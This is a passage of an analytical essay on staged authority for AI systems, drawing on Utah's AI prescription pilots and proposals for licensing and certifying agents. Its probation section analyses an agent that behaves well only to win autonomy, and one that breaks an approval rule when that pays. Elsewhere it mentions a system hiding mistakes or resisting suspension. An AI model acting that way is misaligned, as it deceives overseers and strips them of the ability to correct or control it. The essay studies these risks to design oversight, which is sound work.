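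The first pilot began in January 2026. A system made by Doctronic asks patients about side effects and changes in their health, then decides whether to renew a prescription that a clinician wrote. It cannot renew controlled drugs, injections, pain medication or stimulants for attention disorders. Under the plan described in Mondaq's *Testing The Boundaries Of Artificial Intelligence In Care Delivery*, clinicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system may approve renewals in that class on its own.

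Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives early results. The system recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. When it did not recommend renewal, the doctors thought it was right 69 per cent of the time and too cautious 31 per cent. At these rates, 1,000 requests would produce about 65 recommended renewals that a doctor would refuse or question and about 87 needless delays. The number of cases was limited, and the doctors who judged them were part of the programme.

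Whether 250 reviews are enough depends on how common the error is. If doctors dispute 9 per cent of renewals, about 22 disputes should appear among the 250, enough to notice. But a system that makes a dangerous mistake once in 500 renewals has about a 61 per cent chance of getting through all 250 reviews without making one, and would make around 200 such mistakes in its next 100,000 renewals.

The disagreement rate also depends on how carefully the doctors review. If they read only half of the recommendations and approved the rest unread, a 9 per cent rate of disagreement overall would mean 18 per cent among those they read. Approval fatigue can therefore make the record appear to justify ending supervision. Planting errors among the recommendations would show how closely the doctors were reading.

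Utah's medical licensing board, which was not consulted, asked the state on 20 April to suspend the pilot. The state refused, saying that a doctor still reviewed every refill, according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026). Doctors could not opt their own patients out. In July, Perrone's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that five AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversaw the pilot, and that Doctronic expected to fully automate refills soon. In October, Origo reported that every renewal still needed a doctor's approval.

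The protest did have some effect. The state removed two drugs from Doctronic's list, and the next company, Nolla Health, met the licensing board before its pilot began on 5 October. Nolla's system goes beyond renewals. It examines photographs of a patient's face and can write a first prescription for any of eight acne creams and gels. A doctor chosen by the licensing board oversees the reviews, which HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) describes:

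| Stage | When a doctor checks | Share checked |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Before the prescription goes out | All |
| Next 400 patients | Weekly, afterwards | All |
| Later patients | Monthly, afterwards | At least 10 per cent |

The largest transfer of authority comes at patient 101. From then on, the doctor still reads every prescription, but only after the system's decision has taken effect. The last stage, a random 10 per cent check, saves the most time but detects rare errors poorly. If five patients receive a dangerous prescription in one month, the check has a 41 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. That may be an acceptable risk for acne creams, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling.

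Two other companies received agreements at the same time. August AI will renew existing prescriptions, and Expect Fitness will plan exercises for pelvic floor disorders. Both need the regulators' written approval before they reduce human oversight. This requirement is a better safeguard than a patient count alone.

Bressman told Perrone that Utah had in effect given a medical licence to something that is not human. The state disagrees, and the Western Journal's *AI Is Replacing Doctors Already* quotes Utah as saying that joining the programme does not mean the state has "approved, endorsed, certified, or vouched for the product". In slides from *AI in Clinical Medicine*, the state acknowledges that there is no framework for such a system's competence, scope or oversight, and no standard way to report near misses. A new working group will review the evidence and advise the medical board.

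### Where the comparison with professions breaks down

A licence for an AI system covers every copy, whereas a nurse's licence covers one person, who treats one patient at a time. Suppose 2 per cent of nurses would overlook a certain drug interaction. Among 1,000 clinics with one nurse each, about 20 would make that mistake. If all 1,000 used one AI system that overlooked the interaction, they would all make the mistake. But one correction would fix every copy, and tests of one copy are good evidence of how the others will perform, though not conclusive, since patients differ between clinics. Bergman cites a hospital system for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, as proof that a vendor's good results may not hold elsewhere.

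Software also changes faster than people do. Morrell and colleagues would have the FDA review a learning system again if a change fell outside a plan the agency had approved and led to a new intended use. An update that doubled the system's errors on children's ear infections without changing its intended use could escape this review. Tying the licence to one version would close the gap but delay urgent repairs. A state could allow an immediate repair if the product then returned to closer supervision until it passed the tests again.

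Discipline also works differently for AI systems. The threat of losing a licence, and with it a livelihood, affects a nurse's decisions even when nobody checks them. An AI system has no income or career to protect, so suspending it stops the harm but would deter it only if training had given it a goal that suspension would frustrate. Such a goal would also give the system a reason to hide its mistakes or resist suspension, so regulators should not want it to have one.

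The penalties therefore fall on the developer, which can at least repair the system. They have to grow with the number of patients to deter a company. The Cicero Institute's bill gives the example of insurance that pays up to $3 million in total. That is $1,000 a visit for a doctor with 3,000 visits, but $3 a visit for an AI system with a million. The August version adds that insurance must take the scale of the service into account, but keeps the same example.

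Unlike nurses, AI companies are campaigning for their products' independence rather than their own. Semafor's *Utah becomes first US state to test AI prescriptions* (2026) reports that Doctronic was already discussing approval with several states in January. Nolla charges about $5 a month for its app. If a doctor's time costs $150 an hour, that fee covers two minutes a month, so the business can hardly survive with close supervision. This creates strong commercial pressure for autonomy, even if the software has no goals.

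### Staged authority outside medicine

Proposals for general-purpose agents use the same idea without the professional vocabulary. Feng and colleagues, who defined the five levels of autonomy, suggest "autonomy certificates", in which an outside body sets the highest level at which an agent may operate. A 2026 Google DeepMind proposal on how agents should delegate work puts more weight on withdrawing permissions. An agent would keep a permission only while its supervisors trusted it, and would lose it automatically if monitoring detected suspicious behaviour. In a practical example from July, people at OpenAI made this kind of decision about the company's long-running internal model when they withdrew access and later restored some of it.

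A regulator can revoke a digital permission in seconds, while disciplining a nurse may take months. But as with any widely used system, revocation may become too disruptive once people depend on the AI. Expiry dates help because authority then ends unless somebody decides to continue it. Bergman's renewable licence works this way, as does Nolla's agreement, which lasts one year with a possible extension of two more. Under the Cicero Institute's two-thirds rule, by contrast, the AI keeps its authority if the board is divided.

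### The incentive to look reliable on probation

Under staged authority, an agent gains autonomy through a good record, so an untrustworthy agent that wants autonomy can behave well until it is granted. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that an agent is untrustworthy, and that an untrustworthy agent would normally exceed its authority in 5 per cent of tasks. If a trustworthy agent never does so, 100 clean tasks reduce the chance that the agent is untrustworthy to less than 0.1 per cent. But if an untrustworthy agent would behave perfectly throughout probation to gain autonomy, the developer learns nothing from the clean record and the chance remains 10 per cent.

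Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes the character and conduct the company wants from the model. It includes a commitment to "aim to give Claude more autonomy as trust increases". Anthropic also uses the document in training, so Claude can learn that greater trust leads to more autonomy.

One reply is that a promise gives an agent that wants autonomy a reason to wait for it. The agent described earlier gained 20 a day by not having to ask and valued the permanent removal of an approval rule at 200. If breaking the rule takes effort and risk worth 150, the agent does better to break it. If the supervisor promises to lift the rule after ten days of good conduct, breaking it now gains the agent only those ten days, worth about 130, so it does better to wait. The promise makes rule-breaking less attractive, but it also makes a good record less informative,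 because an agent that wants autonomy now has a reason to build one.

Anthropic aims to train a model whose good behavior does not depend on the reward of greater autonomy. Under its constitution, Claude should act the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested, and should give human oversight a priority that does not depend on its other aims. The constitution also urges extreme caution about giving AI high-stakes power that people could not take back. If training produces such a model, the promise of greater autonomy does no harm. A probation period has to determine whether training has succeeded, but good conduct alone cannot show this.

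The better protection is never to end probation completely. If random checks continue and the supervisor can still withdraw authority, an agent that behaves well only to keep its freedom has a reason to continue. This works only if the checks can detect misconduct and a single serious act would not put the agent beyond control. A long record of harmless tasks should not qualify an agent to take irreversible actions, such as wiping a company's only backup.

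There is little evidence that current models behave well in order to earn autonomy. PropensityBench offered models authority for finishing a job, not for staying within limits. Researchers could test this directly by telling half of a group of agents that a clean record brings standing permission, then comparing how both halves behave when monitoring appears to be off.

Companies can exploit probation even if their systems have no such motive. A developer could send difficult patients to human doctors during the trial, or use an expensive model to earn the licence and a cheaper one afterwards. Regulators can guard against this by recording which cases the system declined and linking the licence to the version they tested.

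### Making supervision cheaper without widening authority

An organisation can also reduce the burden of asking and leave the agent's authority as it is.

| Measure | What it relieves | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Do not charge the agent for questions in training | The agent's incentive to avoid asking | The supervisor's time, which needless questions may increase |
| Group requests for approval | The supervisor's interruptions | Some delay, and the temptation to approve a whole list at once |
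| Let the agent do other work while it waits | Idle time | The supervisor's reading |
| Set aside paid hours for review | The supervisor's other duties | The employer's expense |

Removing the penalty for asking questions changes only the agent's incentives. The agent must also get full credit for a job it finishes after asking, which PACT's reward did not give. The supervisor and the firm would still want to stop the questions as much as before, or more if the agent asked more often.

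Grouping approvals saves supervisors time without giving the agent more authority. In the earlier example, a developer spent 20 minutes answering 40 separate questions. Suppose the developer needs 20 of the 30 seconds for each question to recall what the agent is doing. If the agent presents the questions in four groups of ten, the developer has to recall this only four times, and answering takes eight minutes instead of 20. The 12 minutes saved are 60 per cent of what the developer would save by abolishing the questions.

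The method suits actions that can wait and do not depend on one another. The supervisor should have to answer each request separately, riskiest first, because approving ten requests with one click would make it easy to miss a dangerous one.

In Nolla's weekly reviews, a doctor also checks prescriptions in batches, but only after they have gone out. A doctor could instead review each day's prescriptions in one sitting before they went to the pharmacy. Patients with mild acne would wait up to a day longer for a cream, and the doctor could still stop a bad prescription before anyone used it.
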